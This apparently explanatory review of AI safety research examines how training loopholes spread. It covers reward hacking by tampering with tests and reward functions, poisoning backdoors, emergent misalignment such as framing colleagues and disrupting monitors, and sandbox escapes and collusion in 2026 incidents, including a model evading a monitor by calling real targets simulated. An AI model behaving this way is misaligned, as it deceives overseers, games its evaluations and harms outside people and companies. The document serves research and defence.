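To isolate the effect of the share of cheating examples, the researchers made fine-tuning sets of 2,000 examples, of which 5%, 10% or 20% were cheats. Higher shares led to earlier cheating in three small models and to higher final rates of cheating in two of them. The researchers conclude that the share is the cause, but because the set size was fixed, the number of cheats also rose, from 100 to 200 to 400. This experiment alone therefore cannot separate the effect of the share from the effect of the number.

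Comparing their experiments is more informative. Llama-3.2-3B stayed below a 20% hack rate after fine-tuning on about 187 cheats among 15,599 examples, but reached about 80% after 100 cheats among 2,000. One of the Qwen models ended at about 60% when it went straight into reinforcement learning, but at only about 19% when it was first trained on 2,000 examples, 95% of them honest. Both comparisons support dilution, probably because the honest examples taught the models to solve the puzzles and so raised h. However, the researchers didn't design these comparisons as tests, and the amount of training differed between the experiments.

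The effects of the study's reward penalties also fit the threshold. When a program detected cheating, the researchers reduced the model's reward by 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75. With an f of 100%, exploiting then earns more reward on average than honest work only if the model's honest success rate is below 75%, 50% or 25%, respectively. The penalties brought the hack rate below 20%, and the larger ones worked better.

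*Right in the Right Way* (2026) tested a different kind of pressure against cheating on the same puzzles. Its method, VARL, added a reward for outputs that a second model could not distinguish from a set of demonstrations, 10% of which were cheats. The trained model solved nearly as many puzzles as one trained with a perfect grader, and rarely cheated. The researchers' explanation is that once cheating becomes much more common than in the demonstrations, the second model can use it to identify the trained model's outputs, which lowers their reward. If so, mostly honest examples can limit an exploit even when the loophole is open everywhere. The researchers caution that this depends on the demonstrations containing desirable behaviour.

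The models also learned to cheat in ways beyond the original loophole. On ordinary programming problems with a few visible tests, 38% of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model's solutions that passed those tests were cheats, up from 3% before any training. The model had cheated on the puzzles by rewriting the test file, but on these problems it wrote the expected answers into its code. A developer who checks only where the original trick works would miss this kind of spread.

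### A fixed number of poisoned documents

The best-known evidence that absolute numbers matter more than shares comes from research on data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful examples in a model's training data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained language models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, on ordinary text mixed with a few poisoned documents. Each poisoned document contained a trigger phrase followed by gibberish, to create a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour that appears only after the trigger.

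All the models produced gibberish after the trigger when trained with 250 poisoned documents, and none did with 100. The largest model saw more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest, so the 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text but only 0.00016% of the largest's. Souly and colleagues also found that in fine-tuning, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to how many poisoned examples the attack needed.

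If the same were true of loopholes, a thousandth or even a millionth of training could be enough, and adding sound environments would be no defence. But the attack resembles the case where the model can tell environments apart, because clean documents don't contain the trigger and so give the model little reason to unlearn its response to it. In the fine-tuning experiments, the clean data even included refusals of the same kinds of harmful request without the trigger, which taught the model to keep the two situations separate.

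This may also explain why *Countdown-Code* found that the share of cheats mattered. It suggests that its much smaller models needed a higher concentration of bad examples, but Souly and colleagues' smallest model was smaller than any of them. More likely, the honest and cheating solutions competed directly because they answered the same kind of puzzle with no trigger to separate them.

Poisoning also differs from reinforcement learning because an attacker writes the 250 documents, and the model learns from them even if it would never have produced such text itself. In reinforcement learning, the model produces the examples, so the number of rewarded exploits depends partly on the training process and isn't fixed in advance.

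The poisoning result is also weak evidence about how long a backdoor lasts. When Souly and colleagues continued training one of their models on clean data, its backdoor slowly weakened, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poison. They did not test whether a backdoor survives the later training that turns a raw model into a product, and they studied only a few simple behaviours. So the result is a good reason not to assume a loophole is harmless just because it affects a small share of the training environments, especially if the exploit has a recognisable trigger, but 250 isn't a safety limit for loopholes.

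### A reward for goblins

A behaviour rewarded only in a narrow setting can also spread because nothing else in training discourages it. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) investigates why its models started mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1, the word "goblin" became 175% more common in ChatGPT's answers.

OpenAI traced the habit to a reward for "Nerdy", one of several personalities users could choose. The reward was meant to encourage a playful style, but in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, it tended to score answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than other answers to the same problem. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. By these figures, a Nerdy response was about 78 times as likely to mention one as any other response, so the habit remained strongest in the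 personality where training had rewarded it.

Training applied the reward only under the Nerdy instructions, but the behaviour spread beyond them. As mentions rose in samples with the instructions, they rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without them. For a rare behaviour, equal proportional growth means a nearly equal change in log-odds, so the carry-over, κ, was close to 1.

In the model above, sound training offers the most protection when carry-over is 1, because it then reduces the behaviour everywhere. But a goblin in a metaphor barely worsens an answer about something else, so the rest of training would have done little to discourage it. The episode therefore illustrates an exploit that carries no penalty when tried. Training would probably do more to discourage a behaviour that made other answers worse, such as special-casing tests.

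The share of training episodes with the faulty reward is unknown, since 2.5% is the share of responses that users received. Reinforcement learning also wasn't the only way the habit spread. OpenAI found many examples with goblins and gremlins in the data for fine-tuning GPT-5.5, and warns of a loop in which a model's own outputs become training examples that strengthen the habit. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, but it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 because its training had begun before OpenAI found the cause. A loophole can also affect models that never trained in the environment where it was open, if one model's outputs are used to train the next.

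## Whether learning to cheat on some tasks changes conduct on others

A loophole's reach is the set of environments where one trick earns reward, but training on the trick may also change how the model behaves elsewhere. The *Countdown-Code* model, for instance, later cheated on ordinary programming problems in a way it had not practised. If such side effects are large, counting rewarded exploits understates the damage.

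A model that has learned to cheat on some tasks could change in at least three ways. It could reuse the same trick wherever it works, for example by ending the test run early in an unfamiliar programming environment. It could become more inclined to look for new tricks, which we can call *exploit-seeking*. Or it could misbehave where doing so would not raise its score, such as by lying to a user or framing a colleague.

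Dilution limits some of these outcomes better than others. If the model only reuses the same trick, the share of faulty environments already accounts for it, because sound environments discourage the trick and a repair removes its reward. Exploit-seeking is harder to contain because it makes the model more likely to try exploits it would otherwise almost never try. One loophole could then make a hundred others easier to find, and repairing it would not undo that. Misconduct in situations with no score would be the best argument for treating a single loophole as a security breach, because users could encounter it anywhere and the graded environments might never discourage it.

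Researchers call broad misconduct after narrow training *emergent misalignment*. Betley and colleagues introduced the name in a 2025 paper, where they found that models fine-tuned to write insecure code also misbehaved in conversations unrelated to programming.

### Fine-tuning on examples of cheating

*Reward hacking behavior can generalize across tasks* (Nishimura-Gasparian et al., 2024), an early study, used eight sets of multiple-choice questions in which a dishonest or unethical answer earns the higher score. The researchers trained GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model, on four sets with mild cheating, such as agreeing with a user who thinks summer is hot because the Earth is closer to the sun. They then tested it on the other four, which involve more serious cheating. In one of these, an email assistant earns the higher score by hiding a message that accuses it of deleting its owner's mail.

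When the model imitated answers that another model had written to win approval, its hack rate on unfamiliar question sets was 1.3 to 2.0 times that of the best comparison model. A simple form of reinforcement learning, in which the model answered each question five times and trained on the highest-scoring answer, had a larger effect. After 15 rounds, the hack rate on the four test sets was on average 2.6 times as high as before. The rate rose 19 percentage points where the model chose between an honest program and one that special-cased the tests, but only 1 point on the email assistant test.

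The test questions differed in kind from the training questions, so the result is evidence that the model looked for exploits and didn't just reuse ones it had learned. But the model only had to pick the cheating answer from a list that always included it. Part of the effect may also come from fine-tuning itself, since imitating honest answers raised the hack rate in most settings too. The experiment can't show whether the model would misbehave without a score, because the unethical option was always the high-scoring one.

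Taylor and colleagues' *School of Reward Hacks* (2025) covers a wider range, with 1,073 tasks of 35 types, of which only 100 involve programming (according to Khursheed, Morris and Roger's *It's Just a Small Weapon*, 2026). Each prompt includes a flawed scoring rule. For example, the task may be to write a thank-you note that is scored by the number of phrases like "grateful". Taylor and colleagues fine-tuned models on answers that gamed such rules. The models then cheated more on unfamiliar tasks, including some where the cheating was more serious, and some models also became misaligned in other ways. So fine-tuning on harmless cheating can produce both exploit-seeking and misconduct on tasks with no score to game. But exploit-seeking is easier here than in most training environments, because the prompt reveals the scoring rule and the model doesn't have to discover the loophole.

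EleutherAI's fine-tuning experiment measured models' ability to find exploits separately from their willingness to use them. GPT-OSS 20B and Qwen 3 32B were each trained with ten passes over only 371 examples of 13 kinds of exploit. Afterwards, they found other kinds about equally often when asked to, but when not asked, GPT-OSS cheated in about 25% of cases and Qwen in fewer than 5%. Fine-tuning mostly made the models more reliable at exploits they could already find on request, although a few exploits, such as replacing a required function with a mock version, appeared only afterwards. All the problems involved programming, so the experiment did not test conduct on tasks without a score.

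Reinforcement learning, which reinforces only what the model itself produces, is a better test than fine-tuning of what a loophole does.

### Three exploits that worked on every problem

MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2025 that models which learned reward hacking in the company's own training environments also misbehaved in unrelated tests. Because outsiders cannot train those models or use those environments, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute repeated the experiment with open ones in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. They trained Olmo 3 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B and 120B on competitive programming problems. The problems had the same three loopholes as in Beigi and colleagues' study, one of which lets a program end the run before the tests fail.

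The researchers told the models about these holes in two ways. In the prompted version, the instructions described the exploits and asked the model not to use them. In the other version, the model first trained on about 70,000 invented documents, such as news articles and blog posts, that described the exploits. The prompts during reinforcement learning then did not mention them. All four models learned to cheat in most of the prompted runs. With the documents alone, both Olmo models learned to cheat, but neither GPT-OSS model did.

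Every problem had the same three loopholes, so training rewarded reusing them. The study did not test whether the model sought out exploits, but it measured broader misconduct with six tests from the Anthropic study. These include open-ended questions about the model's views, a scenario in which the model can disrupt a monitoring system, and one in which it can frame a colleague. Golechha and colleagues averaged the misconduct rates over the six tests.

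| Model | How it learned of the exploits | Average over six tests | Framing a colleague | Average over the other five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, first run | documents | 12.8% | 65% | 2.4% |
| Olmo 7B, second run | documents | 10.0% | 39% | 4.2% |
| Olmo 32B, first run | documents | 6.3% | 25% | 2.6% |
| Olmo 32B, second run | documents | 5.7% | 15% | 3.8% |
| Olmo 32B | prompt | 6.4% | 27% | 2.3% |
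| GPT-OSS 20B | prompt | 4.1% | 4% | 4.1% |

The last column, calculated from the others, shows how much the averages depend on one test. Olmo 7B's first run has the highest average in the table, but it falls to 2.4% without the colleague scenario. GPT-OSS 20B hardly ever framed the colleague and instead disrupted the monitor in 18% of cases. A model with a generally bad character should do worse on most of the tests, but these models did not.

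Some of the misconduct also appeared without any cheating, in a control where the researchers ran the same reinforcement learning with the loopholes closed. Olmo 32B's scores were clearly higher after cheating than in the control. For Olmo 7B the difference was less certain, because the control model had also drifted towards misconduct. Fine-tuning Olmo 32B on insecure code, the method first used to produce emergent misalignment, raised its average score by only about 4 points. The modest scores may therefore reflect these models and tests as much as the effects of reward hacking.

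The researchers also made the scoring stricter. The original judges had marked gibberish, confusion and academic discussion as misconduct, which made weaker models look malicious. The new judge counts only clearly bad intent or deliberate harm. The remaining cases are therefore more convincing, but the rates are hard to compare with Anthropic's.

### Many exploits and little broad misconduct

Khursheed and colleagues took their training tasks from an earlier project that tested what a model learns when the exploits are many and varied. Its researchers trained GPT-OSS 120B and Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on a large set of hackable programming environments. They planted no documents about the exploits, but the models found the first ones fairly easily. Both learned to cheat in many ways, such as overwriting tests and reading out the expected answers. In one environment,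 the researchers thought the tests were safe because the model could not edit them, but GPT-OSS replaced the program that ran the commands with one that always reported success.

The cheating carried over to environments outside training. Both models attempted exploits more often than before on the School of Reward Hacks, on programming tasks that no honest solution can pass, and in a chess game against a strong program. GPT-OSS also found new tricks, such as doing the long calculations before the timer started in a task designed to test whether it would take more processors than it was allowed.

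But the models did not search hard for exploits. In new environments they often tried the first exploit they thought of and then stopped. In a maze task, a model could have found the file containing the reward function and seen from it how to game the task. It rarely looked for the file, but when it did, it gamed the task successfully. The researchers concluded that the models had learned a set of strategies but only a slight drive to use them.

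To check for misconduct when no score was at stake, they ran the six tests from the Anthropic study before and after training. The rates stayed near zero, except that Kimi sometimes disrupted the monitor, which it had also done before training.

Even so, reward-hacking training can change how much a model's behaviour depends on what it takes the grader to want. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, measured this with two copies of the same model. They fine-tuned one copy on invented documents in which graders reward a certain coding style and another authority, such as the developer, prefers the opposite. The other copy got the reverse. They then compared how often each copy wrote in that style:

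grader gap = rate when the grader wants the style − rate when the grader wants the opposite

For example, if a model uses the style 90% of the time when the grader wants it and 10% of the time when the other authority does, the gap is 80 points. A large gap means the model sides with the grader. Højmark and colleagues applied the test to two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to reward hack. The gap was 86 points in the model based on GPT-OSS 120B, compared with 33 in the original. The gap changed far less in the model based on Kimi K2.5, which matched Redwood's view of how deeply each model had absorbed the cheating.

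Coding style is harmless, so the result is not evidence of misconduct. It does suggest how exploit-seeking could arise, since a model that puts the grader's preferences above the developer's has a reason to cheat wherever it can work out how the grader scores.

### Cheating against the model's own rules

Khursheed and colleagues tested whether training a model to follow good rules would protect it. They trained GPT-OSS 20B on a short set of principles, including never to game an evaluation. The training used documents, example answers and reinforcement learning with an AI judge. They then trained the model for 50 updates on hackable programming tasks, with 40 tasks per update and eight episodes per task, or 16,000 episodes in all.

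The models were tested on programming tasks whose tests had been altered to contradict the instructions, so that only cheating could pass them. The prompt told the model to stop and report such tests. On one collection of these tasks, the hack rate of the original GPT-OSS 20B, without the principles, rose from 3% to 38% after training in hackable environments. Two versions with the principles, which differed in the reason given for the rules, reached 52% and 13%. After the same amount of training on bug-fixing tasks whose tests they could not tamper with, these two versions cheated in only 0.5% and 6.4% of cases. The hackable environments therefore caused most of the cheating in the first version, but only about half of it in the second. Each control is a single run, so the difference for the second version could be due to chance.

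Cheating carried over to some tasks more than others. On the School of Reward Hacks, which consists mostly of writing tasks, the models with the principles still cheated about half as often as the original model after the same training. The researchers also added conversational questions, including some about not gaming a metric, and rewarded answers that followed the principles. These questions made up about a quarter of the text in each update. Cheating on the impossible programming tasks did not fall, but on the School of Reward Hacks the models cheated in about 25% of cases, compared with 37% when the added questions were ordinary chat.

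This limits dilution, because sound training weakens an exploit only to the extent that its effect carries over to the faulty environments (κ in the previous section). Training on honesty in conversation apparently carried over to other written answers but hardly at all to programming. A developer who dilutes a programming loophole with very different sound tasks should therefore expect little benefit.

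The models rarely misbehaved when their answers weren't scored. Khursheed and colleagues asked each model eight open questions, 25 times each, and at most 0.5% of the answers were egregiously misaligned. In a test of honesty, one version lied in 18.6% of cases before the final training, 29.4% after the hackable tasks and 25.2% after the sound bug-fixing tasks. The other version lied in 18.2% of cases before, 20.0% after the hackable tasks and 22.7% after the sound ones, so the sound tasks raised its rate more. Much of the rise seems to come from programming practice of any kind, though a study without the sound tasks for comparison might have blamed it on cheating.

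The principles may have had one unwelcome effect. On a second collection of impossible tasks, AI monitors caught fewer of the cheating attempts by models with the principles than of those by the original model. On the 70 tasks where every model cheated, the monitors did about equally well for each model, so the difference comes mostly from which tasks each model cheated on, not from better concealment.

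### Eighty faulty environments from real training

The most alarming result comes from an experiment that Anthropic described in a news post of 31 August 2026. The company deliberately trained a model of its large Opus class on 80 of its own faulty environments. Models had exploited some of these in real training runs, and reviewers had found the others to be hackable. Anthropic then tested the model in simulations based partly on the incidents of summer 2026. Another language model simulated every tool, so nothing could reach a real system.

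The trained model tended to break out of its simulated sandbox and attack simulated systems, both internal ones and those of outside companies. It was willing to tamper with its own reward function and, to satisfy a grader, to give advice on building biological weapons. It also repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring to cheat on a task. In the cybersecurity simulations, the same model before this training and several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved less.

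This is strong evidence that learning to cheat can lead to more serious misconduct than the cheating itself, at least in a very capable model. However, most of the listed behaviours were still aimed at getting a better score. A model that attacks a company's servers to pass a test is seeking exploits with far fewer limits, but it is not necessarily malicious. The distinction may not reassure users, since they also set tasks and judge the results. It matters for prevention, because removing signs that a task is scored might stop exploit-seeking but would not stop general malice.

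The post gives no rates for these behaviours, so they might be frequent or rare. Anthropic also had a stake in the comparison, which supports its view that its work on environment quality had made its released models safer. The company does add that it does not believe cheating is the only cause of the summer's incidents. In the same research, it found that environments designed to teach good conduct could substantially reduce reward hacking and the pursuit of reward. By contrast, Khursheed and colleagues found only a small effect from single conversational questions, and suggest that longer tasks in which the model acts as an agent might have worked better.

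### More reasoning about graders with little successful cheating

In all the experiments so far, the researchers set out to make cheating common. OpenAI (2026) instead studied an ordinary stretch of training for its reasoning model o3, before any safety training, and found very little successful reward hacking in the training environments. Over that period, the model reasoned more and more about who might be grading or watching it. OpenAI calls this *metagaming*, a term from tabletop games for using knowledge from outside the story.

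In tests of its conduct, the model recognised that it was being tested in 20.6% of its answers, up from 2%, although its training contained no such tests. In programming evaluations, it also reasoned more about graders and oversight in general. Longer reasoning alone does not explain this increase, which also appeared in a test where the length of its reasoning hardly changed. The model searched its environment for a supposed grader more often too.

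OpenAI found no sign that the model had taken on a villainous character. It gave no misaligned answers to some of the open questions from the emergent misalignment studies. It often misbehaved in staged scenarios that put it under pressure, for example by falsifying a log to avoid a penalty, but in many of these the rate of misbehavior was high throughout training and did not clearly rise. Højmark and colleagues tested several checkpoints from o3's capabilities training and found that later ones sided more with the grader. In one scenario, a late checkpoint's willingness to break a promise depended much more than an early checkpoint's on what it thought the grader rewarded.

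This weakens the assumption that a developer can measure the change in a model by counting rewarded exploits. The count was very low, yet the model came to reason about the grader more, perhaps because such reasoning also helps in sound environments. For example, a model that thinks about hidden tests may write more careful code to pass them. If so, sound training can reinforce a habit that later makes exploits easier to find. However, OpenAI's detectors may have missed some hacking, and the run had no comparison in which every environment was sound.

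### Why the results differ

We can now compare the results on all three outcomes.

| Training | Same trick reused | New tricks | Misconduct without a score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo on flawed questions | not separated from new tricks | hack rate up 1.3 to 2.6 times | not separated from cheating |
| Fine-tuning on the School of Reward Hacks | yes | yes | in some models |
| Fine-tuning on 13 kinds of exploit | not the focus | 25% for GPT-OSS, under 5% for Qwen | not tested |
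| Olmo 3 and GPT-OSS with three exploits | yes, in most prompted runs | not tested | uneven, mostly in one or two tests |
| Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120B with many exploits | yes | yes, but with little persistence | almost none |
| GPT-OSS 20B on hackable programming tasks | 3% to 38% on other programming tasks | small rise on writing tasks | at most 0.5% of answers |
| Opus-class model on 80 real environments | not separated from new tricks | yes, including simulated attacks | most examples involve a score or task |
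| o3 in ordinary training | very little cheating | more reasoning about graders | none in the open questions |

The most consistent finding is that models reuse learned cheats on other tasks. Most studies that looked for exploit-seeking found it in some form. Studies conflict on whether models also misbehave when no score is involved, and researchers have proposed several explanations.

One possibility is that the model must already know about reward hacking. Invented documents could link the exploits to a dishonest character, which reinforcement learning would then strengthen. Golechha and colleagues found some support for this. The documents alone, before any reinforcement learning, raised the misconduct scores of Olmo 32B and GPT-OSS 120B, although MacDiarmid's team had reported no such effect. But Olmo 32B also framed the colleague in 27% of cases after prompted training without documents,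 so the documents are not necessary, unless a prompt that describes the exploits has the same effect. The documents may also contribute to the misconduct directly, in which case part of the rise in the scores is unrelated to the loopholes.

The variety of the exploits may matter as well. A model that uses the same three tricks on every problem might come to act as a cheater in general, whereas a model that needs a different trick for each environment might learn them as separate skills. This fits the contrast between the uneven misconduct that Golechha and colleagues found and the near-zero rates after training on many exploits. Anthropic's 80 environments are harder to explain this way, since they presumably contained many kinds of flaw and produced the most severe conduct. Perhaps variety encourages exploit-seeking rather than malice, and the Opus-class model was better at exploit-seeking.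 The researchers who trained Kimi and GPT-OSS suspected that limited ability partly explained why their models gave up so soon. If so, results from small open models are a poor guide to how far exploit-seeking will go in larger ones.

EleutherAI's comparison shows that the choice of model makes a difference. In Golechha and colleagues' study, the highest misconduct scores came from the Olmo models, which had started from early stages of development. In three separate studies, the GPT-OSS models, which OpenAI had already finished training, showed little misconduct after reinforcement learning when there was no score. Training in good conduct before the loophole appears may give some protection. However, Kimi and GPT-OSS 120B, which had shown almost no misconduct, both became emergently misaligned when the same researchers fine-tuned them on the insecure code from the original study.

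That comparison is one of the most useful because it applies different training to the same models. It suggests that training a model to imitate bad examples changes its general conduct more easily than rewarding its own cheating does. This may be because a model's own exploits come with its reasons for them, such as finishing a hard task, whereas unexplained insecure code looks more like the work of a malicious author. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, and the training content also differed, since one kind used insecure code and the other used reward exploits.

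The penalty that keeps a model close to a reference copy during reinforcement learning may matter too. When Golechha and colleagues raised this penalty, the Olmo models more often cheated without mentioning it in their written reasoning. The researchers suspect that such cheating is closer to memorisation and so affects the model's general conduct less, but they base this on two pairs of runs and do not claim to have shown it. The project with many exploits used no such penalty and still found almost no misconduct, so the penalty cannot be the whole explanation.

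### Whether the model takes the exploit to be forbidden

Another explanation is that the effect of cheating depends on whether the instructions forbid it. A model rewarded for cheating against its instructions may learn to do forbidden things in general, whereas a model that cheats with permission is just being obedient. *Inoculation prompting* applies this idea. The developer tells the model during training that exploits are acceptable or even wanted, then removes the instruction before release, hoping that the cheating has not changed the model's conduct elsewhere. MacDiarmid and colleagues reported that the method worked.

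Golechha and colleagues tested inoculation prompts by training Olmo 7B six times with different endings to its instructions. One run added no ending, and another added a neutral one. In the other four, the ending forbade hacking, called it misaligned, allowed it, or asked for it. The model learned to cheat in all six runs, earliest when asked to and latest when told not to. But the inoculation prompts led to the highest rates of disrupting the monitor and framing the colleague, the opposite of what the theory predicts. The researchers call their results less clear than the original ones. They also used a penalty setting that their later runs suggested would produce less misconduct.

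The researchers who trained on many exploits also tried the reverse. After their model had learned to cheat, they added a warning that circumventing the developers' intent was a clear sign of a "broken, misaligned model". If forbidden cheating corrupts a model, the warning should have increased misconduct. Instead, the hack rate dropped for a while and then rose again, and the rates of misconduct did not change. The model's reasoning never mentioned the warning. Perhaps the model learned to ignore that part of its instructions, and so did not treat cheating as breaking a rule.

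Khursheed and colleagues' principles were a stronger prohibition because the researchers had trained the model to follow them instead of just putting them in a prompt. The models learned to break the rule against gaming evaluations, but egregious misconduct stayed at or below 0.5%. Khursheed and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Jose and Stastny, who trained models on documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable. This did not prevent emergent misalignment once the models had learned to cheat.

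These experiments give little support to the idea that cheating leads to broad misconduct because it was prohibited. Several couldn't have given much, because their models hardly misbehaved to begin with, so a method for preventing misconduct had little to prevent. The idea may still be right for models like Anthropic's.

Permission also made cheating appear earlier in Golechha and colleagues' runs, much as a higher baseline rate would, and the misconduct tests do not measure this drawback. A developer who uses inoculation prompting accepts more reward exploits in the hope that each one does less damage, which makes sense only if the exploits would probably have spread anyway.

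### Few studies vary the faulty share

Whether a loophole is diluted depends on how these effects change when most environments are sound, and the experiments provide very little evidence on that. In Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues' study, between 50% and 100% of the training questions were hackable, which they say is far more than in most real training. Golechha and colleagues opened the three holes in every problem, or in none for the control. Every environment in Khursheed and colleagues' reward-hacking runs was hackable, and all 80 of Anthropic's environments were faulty. Golechha and colleagues report that MacDiarmid and colleagues mixed their invented documents with varying amounts of ordinary text, but that changes how much the model reads about exploits, not how often an exploit earns reward.

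Researchers have mostly compared a faulty share of 100% with one of 0%, while a real loophole may affect 0.1% of a run. These comparisons are more informative when they find little misconduct. If a model trained only on hackable tasks shows almost no misconduct without a score, the same model would probably show no more with a faulty share of 0.1%. If a model becomes dangerous after training only on 80 faulty environments, we learn that the danger exists, but not whether it would still appear if the training also included thousands of sound environments.

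Khursheed and colleagues' run had 16,000 episodes in hackable environments. If only 0.1% of a developer's episodes were in such environments, the developer would need 16 million episodes to include as many. But a long enough run could produce exploit-seeking if that behavior depends on the number of rewarded exploits and not on their share, as the success of data poisoning did.

An experiment could test whether the number of rewarded exploits matters or their share of the training tasks. It would keep the 16,000 hackable episodes and add sound programming tasks, first 144,000 and then about 1.6 million, so that the hackable episodes make up 10% and then 1% of the total. If the number matters, the model should cheat about as often on new kinds of task in both cases, provided the sound tasks do not stop it from finding the exploits. If the share matters, cheating should fall as sound tasks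 are added. The sound tasks would have to resemble the hackable ones, since Khursheed and colleagues' conversational questions had little effect on cheating in programming.

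## Exploits whose first use already does the harm

Some exploits do harm before training can reinforce them or sound environments can dilute them. If a model breaks into a real company's computers during an episode, the damage happens when it acts, even if the attempt gets no reward and the developer never trains on it.

The remedies in the dilution case come too late for such an exploit. Training in sound environments can outweigh the exploit's effect on the model's parameters, and a developer can restore an earlier copy of the model, but neither brings back a deleted record. Christiano's bound offers little reassurance here because ρ, the most that a single decision can change the outcome, is no longer tiny.

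These exploits also have a different weak point, the barrier between the environment and the outside world. A model may cross it to fool a grader, or only because it is trying too hard to finish its task.

### The incidents of 2026

OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) all disclosed such cases in the summer of 2026. All of them happened in tests of hacking ability, which measure a model without updating its parameters.

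On 8 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on a set of hacking exercises called ExploitGym, intending to keep them isolated from one another. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 of them had met on an unauthorized message board, where they exchanged over 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Many of the agents had exercises they could not solve in the intended way, and they seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked. This was reward hacking aimed at a test score. The investigators, from the research organisations METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents to read some 1,300 very long transcripts, so their counts are estimates.

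Anthropic disclosed three incidents on 30 July and later found a fourth, which dated from January. According to Anthropic (2026), they involved four models and seven runs, each with 10 to 34 hours of active work. The models' instructions said they had no internet access, but an outside partner had misconfigured the tests and left it open. Claude Opus 4.7 downloaded a real company's user data and deleted a user account. Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that ran on 15 outside systems, all of which Anthropic believes belonged to security firms that install suspicious software to examine it. The model also entered a security company's live database. Mythos 5 ran out of time before solving its exercise, and the model in the January incident used up its text allowance, so what they did in those incidents did not depend on a successful result.

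AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. Between 25 and 28 July, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of those runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project, but a human maintainer rejected it. AISI found no evidence of resulting real-world harm. So the first use of such an exploit does not always do harm, but here the outcome depended on an outsider's caution.

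### Exposure over many runs

Frequency still matters, because a harm that is unlikely in any one run becomes likely over enough runs. Suppose 1,000 runs can reach the outside world and each has a 0.1% chance of a harmful intrusion. The chance of at least one intrusion is 1 − (1 − 0.001)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. If the developer adds 999,000 sealed runs, the share of runs with an intrusion falls a thousandfold, but the chance of at least one remains 63%. The risk depends on *exposure*, the number of runs in which the harmful action is possible, and on the chance of the action in each of those runs.

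Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts in which it thought a model might have had internet access, and found six runs with an intrusion, or about one in 23,500. A check of 1,000 such runs would have had only about a 4% chance of including an intrusion. If many of the 141,000 runs had no internet access, the rate among those that did must be higher. Anthropic later searched 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found only the same four incidents, so the rate fell to about one in 69 million. The larger search is good evidence that intrusions this serious were rare, but the lower rate doesn't reduce the harm to the companies that the models attacked.

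Four of the seven runs were attempts at the same exercise, and in all four the model mistook the same real company for its fictional target. Runs that share a faulty set-up are not independent, so a second intrusion is much more likely once there has been one. For a given average rate of intrusions, this makes it less likely that any occur, but increases the total damage when they do.

A count of runs also leaves out how many actions the model took in each one. In the Opus 4.7 run that Anthropic studied most closely, the model spent about 1,800 actions on its intended target before it found the real company. A test that stopped after 1,000 actions would have recorded nothing wrong.

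A model may also be slow to stop. Anthropic's internal research model gave up its attack after recognising a real company's name. When Anthropic replayed the run from that point, the model stopped within ten actions 5.5% of the time. If the model had the same independent chance of stopping in every ten actions, the attack would last about 180 more actions on average. Anthropic says it does not know whether the chances are independent, and if they are not, a run could continue much longer.

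Watching for intrusions helps only if someone can block them in time. AISI stopped its runs within about an hour of the alert, but the unsanctioned behaviour had begun three days earlier. Anthropic did not find its January incident until August. When it tested one of its later monitors on the incident transcripts, the monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model had written in its reasoning that the targets were simulated. Without that reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%.

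### Why the AISI rate does not carry over

Ten of 122 runs is 8.2%, but that is an average over very different models. If every run had an independent 8.2% chance of an unsanctioned action, the probability of at least one would be 57% in 10 runs and almost 99% in 50.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned action | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
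| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |
| All | 122 | 10 | 8% |

A different mix of models would have given a different average. Even for this mix, 122 independent runs would leave an uncertainty range of roughly 4% to 15%, and these runs were not independent because some agents reused what an earlier agent had left behind.

The conditions were also unusual. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. It had not told the agents to use the open internet only to download tools, or to leave real people alone. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe it had to go beyond the exercise's scope to solve it, though some agents misbehaved even with correct instructions. AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

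In Anthropic's simulations, Mythos 5's behavior depended heavily on the setting. It took severely harmful actions in 82% of runs of a hacking exercise it could solve only by going out of scope, but never attacked in a simplified version of the Hugging Face attack. The rate would probably be lower than 82% in ordinary use, because an automated tester was trying to provoke misconduct. Newer models are not always safer. AISI reported in September that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted unsanctioned attacks through the software supply chain more often in simulations than earlier OpenAI models did.

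### Spread through messages

In training, an exploit spreads because rewards change the parameters. Agents that can communicate can spread one without any such change. Suppose each of 1,000 agents has a 0.1% chance of finding a working exploit. If they work separately, we expect one use. If they share a message board and everyone copies what works, there is a 63% chance that at least one agent finds an exploit and all 1,000 use it, so the expected number of uses rises to about 630.

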